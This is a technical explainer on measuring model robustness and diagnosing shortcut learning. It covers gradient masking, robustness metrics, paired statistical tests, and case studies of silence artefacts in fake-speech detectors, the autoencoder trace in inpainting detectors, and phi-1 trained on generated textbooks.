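Extreme confidence can leave PGD with no gradient to follow. The usual training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 200 in the network's raw scores. The other class's probability is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the computed gradient of the loss is also exactly zero. Dividing all the raw scores by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but it reduces the lead to 2 and raises the other class's probability to 12%, which restores the gradient.

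Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model, against which PGD was ineffective until they rescaled the model's scores. The problem also arises in models not designed to resist attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on voting data, which often gave their answers 100% confidence. A network trained on perfectly separable synthetic classes may become just as confident.

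Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine newly published defences against worst-case perturbations. Seven relied on gradient masking, and better attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. They listed five warning signs:

- An attack with one step does better than one with many steps, as happened with MAE in Singh and colleagues' tests.
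- An attack that does not use the gradient does better than one that does.
- The attack still fails on some inputs when there is no limit on the size of the change.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient-based search missed.
- Raising the size limit does not raise the success rate.

Any of these is a reason to distrust the result, but their absence is only weak evidence that the result is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the list does not cover every case, particularly defences that inject random noise into the network.

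Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third searches for the nearest input that changes the model's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using the gradient. A model counts as robust on an input only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models, and in all but one case a version that needed slightly more computation found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The standard version lowered the figure by more than 10% for 13 models.

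AutoAttack is still the standard tool for the RobustBench ranking, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a final one. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites evidence that even TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.

### The scores and their weaknesses

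In the table, A₀ is accuracy on clean inputs and A₁ is accuracy on perturbed ones.

| Score | Formula | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | A₀ − A₁ | A model with low clean accuracy has little to lose, so it can look robust |
| Relative accuracy | A₁ / A₀ | The same drop looks worse for a model with low clean accuracy |
| Mean corruption error | Errors under corruption, divided by a reference model's | A model with few clean errors can score well even if it deteriorates badly |
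| Relative mean corruption error | Extra errors due to corruption, divided by a reference model's | A model that is poor on clean inputs has few extra errors to make |
| Effective robustness | A₁ minus the value expected from A₀ | The models learned from different kinds of data |

The floor at chance affects all of these measures. If compression reduces a two-class detector's accuracy from 100% to 50%, its relative accuracy is still 50%, although it now does no better than chance. Subtracting chance from both figures, (A₁ − chance) / (A₀ − chance), gives zero. Averaging over strengths can also hide differences. If two models differ by 20 points at two of the five strengths and are both at chance for the other three, the average difference is only 8 points. A graph of accuracy against strength shows the full difference at each strength.

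Mean corruption error comes from ImageNet-C, which uses the older network AlexNet as its reference. If E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at strength s,

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

and the mean over the 15 corruptions is the final score, usually written as a percentage. The relative version first subtracts each model's clean error:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean]

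The two versions can rank models differently. Suppose the reference model's error rate rises from 40% to 80% under some corruption, model A's from 25% to 65% and model B's from 35% to 68%. Model A has the better corruption error, 81% against 85%, but model B has the better relative corruption error, 83% against 100%, because its error rate rises by 33 percentage points rather than 40.

The mean can also hide a high error on the one corruption that matters, so someone looking for a compression artefact needs the separate figure for each corruption. SqueezeNet, a small image network, has a slightly lower clean error than AlexNet and a mean corruption error of 104%, but its corruption error for JPEG compression alone is 134%.

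Effective robustness takes account of the fact that more accurate models usually do better on perturbed inputs as well. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. For the models without special robustness training, they fitted a curve

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

that predicts accuracy in the new condition from clean accuracy x. Here logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x), expit turns the result back into an accuracy, and w and b are fitted numbers. Effective robustness is A₁ − β(A₀).

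They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. To finish the calculation, suppose the perturbation halves ordinary models' odds of a correct answer (w = 1, b = −ln 2). The first model's original odds are 4 to 1, so its expected accuracy is 2/3, or 66.7%, and its effective robustness is +8.3 points. The second model's original odds are 9 to 1, so its expected accuracy is 81.8% and its effective robustness is −5.8 points, although it is more accurate than the first model in both conditions.

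High effective robustness doesn't make a model useful. On a test of errors among neighbouring video frames, models with adversarial training averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness but were 8.5 points less accurate than the models they came from. Their accuracy dropped less because it was lower to begin with.

The score is also unreliable for comparing models with different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Each group looked more robust when the clean test matched the other group's training data. This happens because a model does worse on a clean test that does not match its own training data, which lowers the accuracy expected of it on other tests.

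A model trained on generated pictures could benefit in the same way if the clean test consists of photographs. Shi and colleagues suggest predicting accuracy from two clean tests, one for each kind of training data. In one comparison between models trained on CIFAR-10 and models trained on ImageNet, this reduced the ImageNet models' apparent advantage from 3.9 points to 0.6.

### Changes that accuracy misses

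A model can keep the same accuracy while many of its answers change. For example, a model that gets half of 100 questions right under each of ten rewordings might get the same 50 right every time, or a different 50 each time. Romanou and colleagues separate these cases by splitting the variance in correctness into a part due to differences between questions and a part due to differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for up to half of the total variance for some models. Each version was asked only once, so some of that variance may come from randomness in the models' answers.

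Smaller effects can show up in the model's probabilities before any answer changes. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests 13 models that answer questions about images, and measures how 19 corruptions change the probabilities of all the answer options. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far nine kinds of ordinary edit, such as JPEG compression, shift the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image. The six models tested, from OpenAI and Meta, were generally not robust by this measure, and the results could predict how much accuracy fell in later tasks.

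### A paired test

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images, first clean and then perturbed, with these results:

| | Right when perturbed | Wrong when perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 740 | 60 |
| **Wrong when clean** | 20 | 180 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, a net loss of 4 points. Only the 80 images whose result changed can show whether this is more than chance. If the perturbation had no overall effect, each of them would be equally likely to change in either direction, like 80 tosses of a coin. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

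z = (60 − 20) / √(60 + 20) = 40 / √80 ≈ 4.5

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance 5% of the time, and one beyond 4.5 less than once in 100,000 times. The 95% confidence interval for the net loss is about 2.3 to 5.7 points.

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends this test over an unpaired one, which compares the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of images. The unpaired test would give a z of only 2.2 here, because it doesn't account for the 920 images whose result stayed the same.

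The number of test images needed depends on how many results change, a point that *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) makes about comparisons between models. With changes in these proportions, a test needs about 400 images to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point loss. If 12% of images went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, the net loss would still be 4 points, but the test would need about 1,000 images. The images must also be independent. Ten noisy copies of each of 100 photographs do not count as 1,000 independent images, so the tester should average the ten results for each photograph before running the test.

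Comparing two models requires a test of the difference between their losses. Suppose a model trained on generated pictures gives the results above, while one trained on photographs has 48 images go from right to wrong and 32 from wrong to right. The second model's loss has a z of 16/√80, or 1.8, which is not significant at the 5% level. But the difference between the two losses, 4.0 and 1.6 points, is not significant either if the two models' changes are unrelated, because 2.4 points then has a z of only 1.9. The results therefore don't show that only the model trained on generated pictures is fragile. Because both models were tested on the same images, their changes may well be related, and a more accurate test would compare them image by image.

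## Showing that the artefact causes the failure

Showing that a model relies on an artefact requires an intervention. If the intervention changes the artefact, leaves the real evidence intact and lowers the model's performance, then the model was relying on the artefact. A tester has to check each part of this argument because any of them can fail.

Measurement can show whether an edit really changed the artefact. UNMASK reran its rules on every edited sentence. Even simple edits are worth checking. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trimmed silence from both ends of genuine and fake speech recordings, counting as silence anything more than 40 decibels quieter than the loudest moment. Before trimming, a simple classifier that saw only the lengths of the silences had an equal error rate of 19–23%. (This is the error rate at the threshold where a detector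 rejects the same share of genuine recordings as it accepts of fakes, and guessing gives 50%.) After trimming, the classifier could still reach 33–36% using the silence that remained, so the edit had weakened the cue without removing it.

Establishing that the real evidence survived is harder, because the tester must first decide what counts as real evidence. General damage or unfamiliar input could also cause performance to fall, so the tester needs a comparison. The direction of the errors helps identify the cause, because adding a learned artefact should push answers towards the same class for every kind of input, as compression did for two of Ricker and colleagues' detectors.

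A model may rely on an artefact even if its performance stays the same when the artefact is perturbed. It may have switched to another cue, or its performance may already have been too poor to drop further.

### Silence in recordings of fake speech

ASVspoof 2019 is a widely used benchmark for detecting fake speech. Its fakes come from text-to-speech programs and from voice conversion programs, which make one person's recording sound like someone else. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that the genuine recordings have much longer silences at the start and end than the fakes, because text-to-speech programs usually produce none. A small network given only the length of the opening silence had an error rate of 15.1%. The error rate of another network, trained on the full recordings, rose from 7.35% to 35.3% when they trimmed the silence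 from the test recordings.

The second result looks like proof of a shortcut, but trimming may have removed real evidence along with the artefact. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, try to separate these possibilities with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. At the top is the mechanism that produced the speech, either a human voice or a synthesis program. It determines the correct label. Three things then shape the recording:

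- **Synthesis traces** come from the way the program builds sound, such as errors in how waves line up. These are the real evidence, because the task is to detect synthesis.
- **Pipeline accidents** also come from the way someone produced the recording, but have nothing essential to do with synthesis. Missing silence and a standard volume are examples.
- **Channel effects**, such as a phone line or a compression format, do not depend on whether the speech is genuine.

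The detector receives only the recording, in which all three are mixed. Rubio and colleagues say the detector has a shortcut if a pipeline accident correlates with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation still depends on that accident when the synthesis traces are held fixed. Changing the channel can harm any detector's performance, even one with no shortcut.

### Comparing genuine and fake recordings

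The first of those conditions concerns only the data. Rubio and colleagues measured eleven properties of each recording and compared the two classes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the distributions of a property in the two classes, and m is their average,

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose 80% of genuine recordings and 10% of fakes start with more than half a second of silence. Then m is 45% for long silences and 55% for short ones, and the divergence is about 0.40.

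Properties related to silence strongly separated the classes in both the training and test sets of ASVspoof 2019. They separated the classes less strongly in the 2021 test set, where the organisers had cut silence from the genuine recordings, and hardly at all in the test set of the newer ASVspoof 5. But the classes still differed in silence in the ASVspoof 5 training set, so adding it to the 2019 training data made the artefact stronger.

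### From relative rises to absolute costs

To test whether detectors used the silence, Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of digital silence or white noise to the start or end of test recordings. They also removed frequency bands, added noise throughout and changed the volume. They applied each change once to the fakes alone and once to both the fake and real recordings. They kept each detector's threshold at the value that worked best on clean recordings.

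They report the results as relative rises in a cost. Under the benchmark's rules, 5% of recordings are fake, and accepting a fake is ten times as costly as rejecting a genuine recording. After scaling, this gives

cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine recordings rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

so accepting everything costs 1 and rejecting everything costs 1.9. For one detector, silence at the start of every recording multiplied the cost by 64. That sounds catastrophic, but the cost on clean recordings was only 0.004.

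The table converts the published rises into absolute figures on the 2019 test set. All four detectors share the same design. Two were trained with added noise and distortion, and the other two with a longer series of random edits that included trimming silence.

| Training edits and data | Clean | Silence at start, fakes only | Silence at start, both classes | Silence at end, both classes | Below 2 kHz removed, both classes |
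|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 2019 | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Noise, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Trimming, 2019 | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.83 |
| Trimming, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.25 |

In the first row, adding silence to only the fakes raised the cost by about 0.26. The genuine recordings had not changed, so the whole increase came from the detector accepting more fakes, roughly an extra quarter of them (between 22% and 29%, because the clean cost is rounded). Adding silence to the genuine recordings as well made almost no difference. A detector that treats silence as a sign of genuine speech would behave this way.

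The absolute figures do not support Rubio and colleagues' conclusion that the detectors trained with trimming ignore silence, which they based on costs that hardly rose or even fell. For the 2019 version, adding silence to the fakes raised the cost from 0.20 to 0.30, so it accepted about 10 percentage points more of them. Adding silence to the genuine recordings too lowered the cost to 0.18, which means it rejected about 6 points fewer of those. Both shifts are towards "genuine", but they roughly cancel in the combined cost, which can therefore hide a dependence that testing each class separately reveals. The version trained on both datasets shifted the other way, catching slightly more of the fakes with added silence but rejecting about 16 points more of the genuine recordings.

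Relative figures also exaggerate the difference between test sets. When the fakes given to the first detector began with white noise, its cost rose 66-fold on the 2019 set but only 67% on the 2021 set, where its cost on clean recordings was already 0.30. The absolute rises were 0.26 and 0.20, so the shortcut did much the same harm on both sets.

The frequency test is harder to interpret. Rubio and colleagues think that removing frequencies below 2 kHz hides the synthesis traces, since it harmed every detector. But the third detector's cost of 1.83 is close to the 1.9 for rejecting everything, so it must have labelled nearly all the genuine speech fake. Speech without low frequencies sounds very unnatural, and its unfamiliarity alone could have produced the same result.

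### Whether the added silence pushed out the speech

The detectors take inputs of 64,600 samples, just over four seconds, and four seconds of added silence fills 64,000 of them. Rubio and colleagues do not state whether they added the silence before or after cutting the recordings to this length. If they added it first and then kept the first 64,600 samples, only 0.04 seconds of the original recording would remain. The test would then have removed nearly all the speech, which is real evidence rather than an artefact.

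The costs suggest that this did not happen. With no speech left, genuine and fake recordings would be nearly identical, and the detector would have to accept the same share of each. Accepting a share a of both classes gives a cost of 1.9(1 − a) + a, which is never below 1. The first detector's actual cost was 0.26.

Adding silence at the end is a second check, because it cannot push out earlier speech if the cut keeps the start of the recording. It still raised the first detector's cost by 0.17, about two thirds of the rise from silence at the start. The difference might be because opening silence is an especially strong cue in this dataset, or because a little speech was lost after all.

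Padding can also change how a network represents the speech itself. Elabid and Arar studied WavLM, a network pretrained on speech, whose first layer rescales its values using the average over the whole recording. Adding zeros changes that average, which changes the rescaled values throughout the speech. In one of WavLM's middle layers, padding short recordings to four seconds changed the features by 31% of their size on average. Rubio and colleagues used a different pretrained network, which may not have this problem, but the result shows that an edit can alter what a later layer receives even if it leaves every sample of the speech untouched.

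Four seconds is also longer than the silences in the training data, so the model may fail because the input is unfamiliar. A tester could help rule this out by adding silences of ordinary length.

### Evidence inside the silence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, attaching silences from genuine recordings to the start and end of fakes. For comparison, they did the same with silences from fake recordings and with quiet white noise. They did not change the genuine test recordings. The table gives equal error rates for three detectors of different designs.

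| Detector | Nothing added | Silence from genuine speech | Silence from fake speech | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 1.1% | 23.1% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| LCNN | 6.8% | 25.4% | 5.1% | 9.3% |
| AASIST | 1.6% | 15.9% | 10.1% | 12.6% |

If length were the only cue, all three additions should have worked about equally well. They nearly did on AASIST, but on SENet it was mainly genuine silence that worked, so SENet must also have been responding to what the silence contained.

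Recorded silence contains breathing, lip sounds and microphone noise, and a synthesis program may leave its own traces there. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on recordings in which they had masked all the speech. SENet had an error rate of 6.2% using silence alone, compared with 18.2% using only the proportion of silence in each recording. For one voice conversion program, known as A18, that proportion was almost useless, with an error rate of 46.3%, but SENet's error rate was still 6.2%. SENet must therefore have detected these fakes from the content of the silence.

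Rubio and colleagues assume that silent stretches contain hardly any synthesis traces, but these results contradict that. Trimming silence therefore removes traces as well as length, so trimming alone cannot show that a detector relied on an accidental cue. Adding digital silence leaves the original recording and all its traces intact. Attaching silence from a genuine recording to a fake adds real evidence of a microphone and a human speaker, so SENet's 23.1% is a poor measure of a shortcut based on length.

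### Changing the training data as well

A factorial design tests every combination of two or more factors. Elabid and Arar trained small classifiers on WavLM's features, with or without trimmed silence, and tested each in both conditions. These are the equal error rates for WavLM's fourth layer on the ASVspoof 2019 test set:

| | Tested with silence | Tested without silence |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with silence** | 1.48% | 7.75% |
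| **Trained without silence** | 5.37% | 5.99% |

Trimming the test recordings raised the error of the classifier trained with silence by 6.27 points and the other classifier's error by only 0.62. The difference between these effects, 5.65 points, is called the interaction. General damage from trimming, such as a clipped first syllable, should harm both classifiers, so it can explain little of the larger increase.

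The right-hand column splits that rise into two parts. Retraining without silence lowered the error from 7.75% to 5.99%, so 1.76 points came from the classifier using the wrong cues for trimmed recordings. The other 4.51 points remained after retraining, so silence contained information that the classifier could not get from the speech, at least with this design and training set.

This table cannot show whether that information was an artefact, but recordings from outside the benchmark can help. In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures, has the opposite pattern: the fakes start with a median of 0.24 seconds of silence and the genuine recordings with none. Silence helped on the benchmark, but training and testing without it reduced the error on In-the-Wild from 18.26% to 15.08%. With only 54 speakers in each class, this improvement could be due to chance,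 though for the fifth layer it was larger and statistically significant.

Elabid and Arar's classifiers examined only the middle four seconds of each recording, so trimming a long recording mostly moves this window to a different stretch of speech. They analysed long and short In-the-Wild recordings separately to check whether this shift explained the change. Trimming only the test audio hardly affected results on the long recordings, so the shift does not explain it.

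The benchmark's voice conversion fakes also provide a built-in comparison. Voice conversion starts from a real recording and keeps its silence, so trimming the silence should matter less for these fakes. Across six classifiers, trimming both training and test recordings raised the error on fakes from one text-to-speech program by 17 to 24 points. For the three voice conversion programs, the error rose by at most 1 point or fell slightly.

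### Inpainting Exchange

Inpainting software fills a chosen region of a photograph with generated content, for example to replace a parked car with a tree. Most current tools pass the whole picture through an autoencoder, which removes fine detail even where nothing was edited. A detector could therefore recognise an inpainted picture from its unedited background alone.

Nebioglu and colleagues tested this with a method they call Inpainting Exchange. They copied the original pixels back into every part of the picture outside the edited region, leaving the generated content unchanged. They made 30,000 triplets from four collections of faces, streets, indoor scenes and general photographs. Each triplet contains an original photograph, its inpainted version and the exchanged version. The table gives accuracy on equal numbers of original and edited pictures.

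| Detector | Accuracy, inpainted | Accuracy, exchanged | Edited pictures caught, inpainted | Edited pictures caught, exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |
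| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% | 15.9% | 15.4% |

Both commercial services' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 55%, almost entirely because they missed edited pictures. UnivFD's accuracy hardly changed, but it was close to chance from the start, so its stable score doesn't show that it is robust. Nebioglu and colleagues also report that the detectors that did best on inpainted pictures lost the most accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Some of that correlation is to be expected, because a detector at 55% has little accuracy to lose.

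### Three factors in one picture

Unlike an ordinary inpainted picture, an exchanged picture has the original background and a seam where original and generated pixels meet. The seam might cause a detector to fail, or the mixture of the two kinds of pixels might be unlike its training data. Nebioglu and colleagues therefore tested six of the eight possible combinations of generated content, autoencoded background and seam. The last column is the share of pictures that Corvi2023 labelled fake.

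| Picture | Generated content | Autoencoded background | Seam | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | No | No | No | 0.01 |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder | No | Yes | No | 0.91 |
| Original content on an inpainted background | No | Yes | Yes | 0.88 |
| Ordinary inpainting | Yes | Yes | No | 0.89 |
| Inpainting Exchange | Yes | No | Yes | 0.11 |
| RePaint, which works without an autoencoder | Yes | No | No | 0.10 |
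| Real patch pasted into a photograph | No | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Generated patch pasted into an autoencoded picture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested |

Autoencoding the background raises the rate by 0.90 without generated content (from 0.01 to 0.91) and by 0.79 with it (from 0.10 to 0.89). Generated content raises the rate by 0.09 on an original background and lowers it by 0.02 on an autoencoded one. The seam changes the rate by at most 0.03.

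The clearest evidence comes from photographs that only passed through the autoencoder. They contain no generated object, yet Corvi2023 labelled 91% of them fake, DDA 94%, and SPAI, the least affected detector mentioned, 61%.

Nebioglu and colleagues describe every version in this test as real, but three of them contain generated content. The correct answer for those three is "fake", so the 0.11 for Inpainting Exchange means that the detector missed 89% of the edits. The comparison of backgrounds is valid whichever label is used.

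The two untested combinations leave small gaps. Pasting a real patch into a real photograph would measure the effect of the seam alone. RePaint partly fills this gap, because it has no seam and still gets only 0.10, but it is a different generator, so its content may be easier or harder to detect. Softening the seam in the exchanged pictures also made little difference, raising Corvi2023's accuracy from 55.4% to 59.3%.

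Nebioglu and colleagues trace 97% of the background's spectral change to the autoencoder. This figure measures change in the images, so it does not mean that 97% of a detector's decisions depend on the autoencoder. The 0.91 in the factorial test is better evidence about detectors.

The autoencoder's trace is real evidence that a picture has at some point passed through an image generator's software. It is an artefact when the task is to tell whether any part of the picture is invented, because an untouched photograph can also have the trace.

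### Testing other causes of the fall

If the exchange harmed detectors only because it altered the picture, other alterations should do similar damage. Nebioglu and colleagues tried blur, JPEG compression at quality 80 and a bright spot of light, all much easier to see than the exchange. With these changes, Hive Moderation's accuracy stayed between 88% and 91%, and Sightengine's between 69% and 84%.

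They also gave detectors only part of each picture. Given only the background, Corvi2023 was 94.9% accurate on inpainted pictures and 56.1% accurate on exchanged ones. Given only the edited region, it was about 75% accurate on both. So the exchange left usable evidence in the edited region, and the detector could respond to it when the background was absent. But the edited region also came out of the autoencoder and carries the same kind of trace, so this result does not show that Corvi2023 can recognise invented content.

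A simple classifier given only the background's frequencies distinguished original from inpainted pictures with a ranking score of 0.941. For original and exchanged pictures it scored exactly 0.500, the only possible score because their backgrounds are identical. This second score is a useful check for mistakes in the code, but it adds nothing to the argument about what detectors use.

A comparison of four inpainting tools provides more. The more a tool altered the background, the more accurate Corvi2023 was:

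| Tool | Change to background | Accuracy, ordinary output | Accuracy, exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.41 | 95.1% | 54.9% |
| SDXL | 2.18 | 91.7% | 56.6% |
| FLUX.1 | 1.63 | 88.2% | 57.1% |
| RePaint | 0.00 | 54.8% | 54.8% |

The correlation is 0.99, although with four tools it depends heavily on RePaint. The order of the other three still fits the explanation.

People may use the background too. In a test with 153 participants, accuracy was 63.8% on inpainted pictures and 56.2% on exchanged ones. Accuracy fell by 15.5 points for pictures of faces where the edit lay outside the face, and by 0.6 points for indoor scenes without faces. The autoencoder had visibly damaged some of the faces, and the exchange repaired them. Because the exchange removes a clue that people can see, their answers cannot confirm that it left all the evidence in place.

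### The objection about small edits

Half of the edits in the benchmark cover less than about 4% of the picture. Perhaps detectors miss exchanged pictures simply because small edits are hard to find, whatever the background looks like. Nebioglu and colleagues answer by comparing edits of the same size. These are the shares of edited pictures that B-Free caught:

| Share of picture edited | Inpainted | Exchanged |
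|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

In each row, the generated pixels are identical in the two columns, so small size alone cannot explain the 44-point gap in the first row. B-Free must have been using the background to detect many of these edits.

But the objection is partly right. The last column rises steeply with size, so small edits are harder to detect once the background no longer reveals them. The table also shows that B-Free responds to something in the edited region. It catches 51% of the smallest edits while wrongly flagging only 2–3% of original photographs, which is far better than guessing. Nebioglu and colleagues describe the 51% as chance, but that would be true if B-Free labelled half of all pictures fake. B-Free appears to rely only partly on the background, while Corvi2023 and the commercial services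 come much closer to relying on it alone.

The result also applies outside the laboratory. Several common tools, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, can restore the original background themselves. The researchers tested Corvi2023 on pictures from three such tools without doing the exchange themselves, and its accuracy was 57–58%.

### A negative control: the dog and the clock

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, provide a negative control almost by accident. They trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound and deliberately paired each kind with a second sound. In one training set, for instance, every clip of applause also contained laughter, and no other clip did. They tested the classifier on applause with and without laughter, and also trained a comparison model on clips without the added sound.

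Each score is the average of the share of target clips that the classifier recognised and the share of other clips that it correctly left out. The last column is the gap for the model trained with the companion minus the gap for the comparison model.

| Target and companion | Companion present | Companion absent | Gap | Comparison model's gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | +7.5 | −9.8 | +17.3 |
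| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | −0.6 | −3.5 | +2.9 |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | +17.6 | +8.3 | +9.3 |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | +13.0 | +0.6 | +12.4 |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | +26.8 | 0.0 | +26.8 |

Four of the models did significantly worse without the companion sound, but the dog model did not (p = 0.433). Although a clock had accompanied every dog in its training set, the model apparently did not use it. This makes it unlikely that the other four models did worse merely because they were trained on clips with two sounds.

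The correction is needed because the two tests use different clips of the target sound. Even the comparison model recognised birds more easily when they were recorded in the wind, so nearly half of the bird gap does not come from a learned shortcut. Applause with laughter was harder for it to recognise, so the uncorrected applause gap is too small. If the errors in the four scores were independent, each corrected gap would have a margin of error of 11 to 13 points. The applause and liquid gaps clearly exceed that, but the bird and car gaps do not. The real margins may be smaller because the tests share many clips.

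The clock has two weaknesses as a negative control. It was one of five shortcuts that Bolaños and colleagues suspected at the start, and they described it as a control only after seeing no effect. Each test also had only about 50 dog clips, so it could have missed a shortcut worth a few points. A tester can make a stronger control by naming it in advance and using enough examples to detect an effect of the size found elsewhere.

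Their second method gives some independent support. They masked short stretches of each clip to find the moments that most affected the classifier's answer, then asked six audio-language models to describe those moments. For the applause, car and liquid models, the agreed descriptions included laughter, male speech and speaking. For birds they got only "continuous sound". The descriptions for the dog model were mostly barks and other animal noises, and did not include a clock.

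### Rival explanations and how to test them

| Rival explanation | Comparison | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The change destroyed real evidence | Make the same change for a model trained without the artefact | That model loses little |
| The changed input is unfamiliar | Use amounts of the artefact that occur in training, and try an equally unusual change that leaves the artefact alone | Ordinary amounts still cause errors, and the unusual change does not |
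| Any damage would have the same effect | Apply blur, noise or compression that is at least as strong | Performance falls less |
| The edit left a trace of its own | Make a sham edit that replaces real content with real content | The answers stay the same |
| Something else changed at the same time | Vary the factors separately in a factorial design | The effect follows the artefact across combinations |
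| Added material pushed the evidence out of the input | Add it at the other end, or lengthen the input | The effect remains |
| The changed examples were harder anyway | Compare versions of the same example, or subtract the gap for a model without the shortcut | A gap remains |
| Opposite errors in the two classes cancelled out | Change one class at a time and count each kind of error | Neither kind of error changes |
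| The model had no accuracy to lose | Check its score before the change | The score was well above chance |

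## Language models trained on generated text

Developers often train language models on text that other language models wrote. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and well-known example, phi-1, which writes short Python programs. The model has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of selected web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises generated by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. StarCoder, a model twelve times as large, solved 34%, or 41.5% with a more helpful prompt.

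### Small changes that confused phi-1

Gunasekar and colleagues report that phi-1 does much worse when the prompt contains grammatical mistakes, though they give no figures or examples of this. They blame training text that varied too little in language and style. Accuracy also falls as prompts get longer, probably because the exercises mostly had short ones. Their published examples show other weaknesses:

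- Asked for a neural network with three layers and a method that applies each layer in turn, phi-1 wrote a correct program. When they asked for four layers, it applied the whole network four times.
- Adding the line "import torch" to the four-layer prompt tended to fix this. Even so, the program they print puts the calculation in a method called "forward", when the prompt asked for one called "rr".
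- In a simulation of a moving point, phi-1 read "x stays unchanged" as an instruction to set x to 0. It got "x stays at x" right.
- When a numbered list gave the point's three possible moves as pairs of numbers, phi-1 added two moves of its own, perhaps by mixing in the numbers of the list.

Going from three layers to four changes the task, so strictly speaking, only the other three examples involve a perturbation. They are also single cases chosen to illustrate weaknesses and do not measure how common the failures are.

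Generated text is only one possible cause. phi-1 is far smaller than StarCoder and ChatGPT, the models it is compared with, and learned from little data. Gunasekar and colleagues also suspect their own filtering of the web text, which would be a fault in how they selected human writing. The earlier phi-1-base cannot serve as a control because it had already learned from the generated textbooks. A proper control would be a model of the same size, trained on the same amount of human-written text and tested on the same altered prompts.

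### What the exercises covered

A different experiment is more informative about the effect of the generated exercises. Gunasekar and colleagues removed about 42,500 of the 879,500 exercises because they closely resembled HumanEval problems, then retrained phi-1.

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without the close matches | StarCoder with helpful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match in the exercises | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
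| 93 without one | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

Near-copies explain only about 7 points of phi-1's 24-point lead on the first group, so the model had not simply memorised answers. It had no lead on the second group, where the three models solved 25, 30 and 27 of the 93 problems. Those scores are too close to rank the models.

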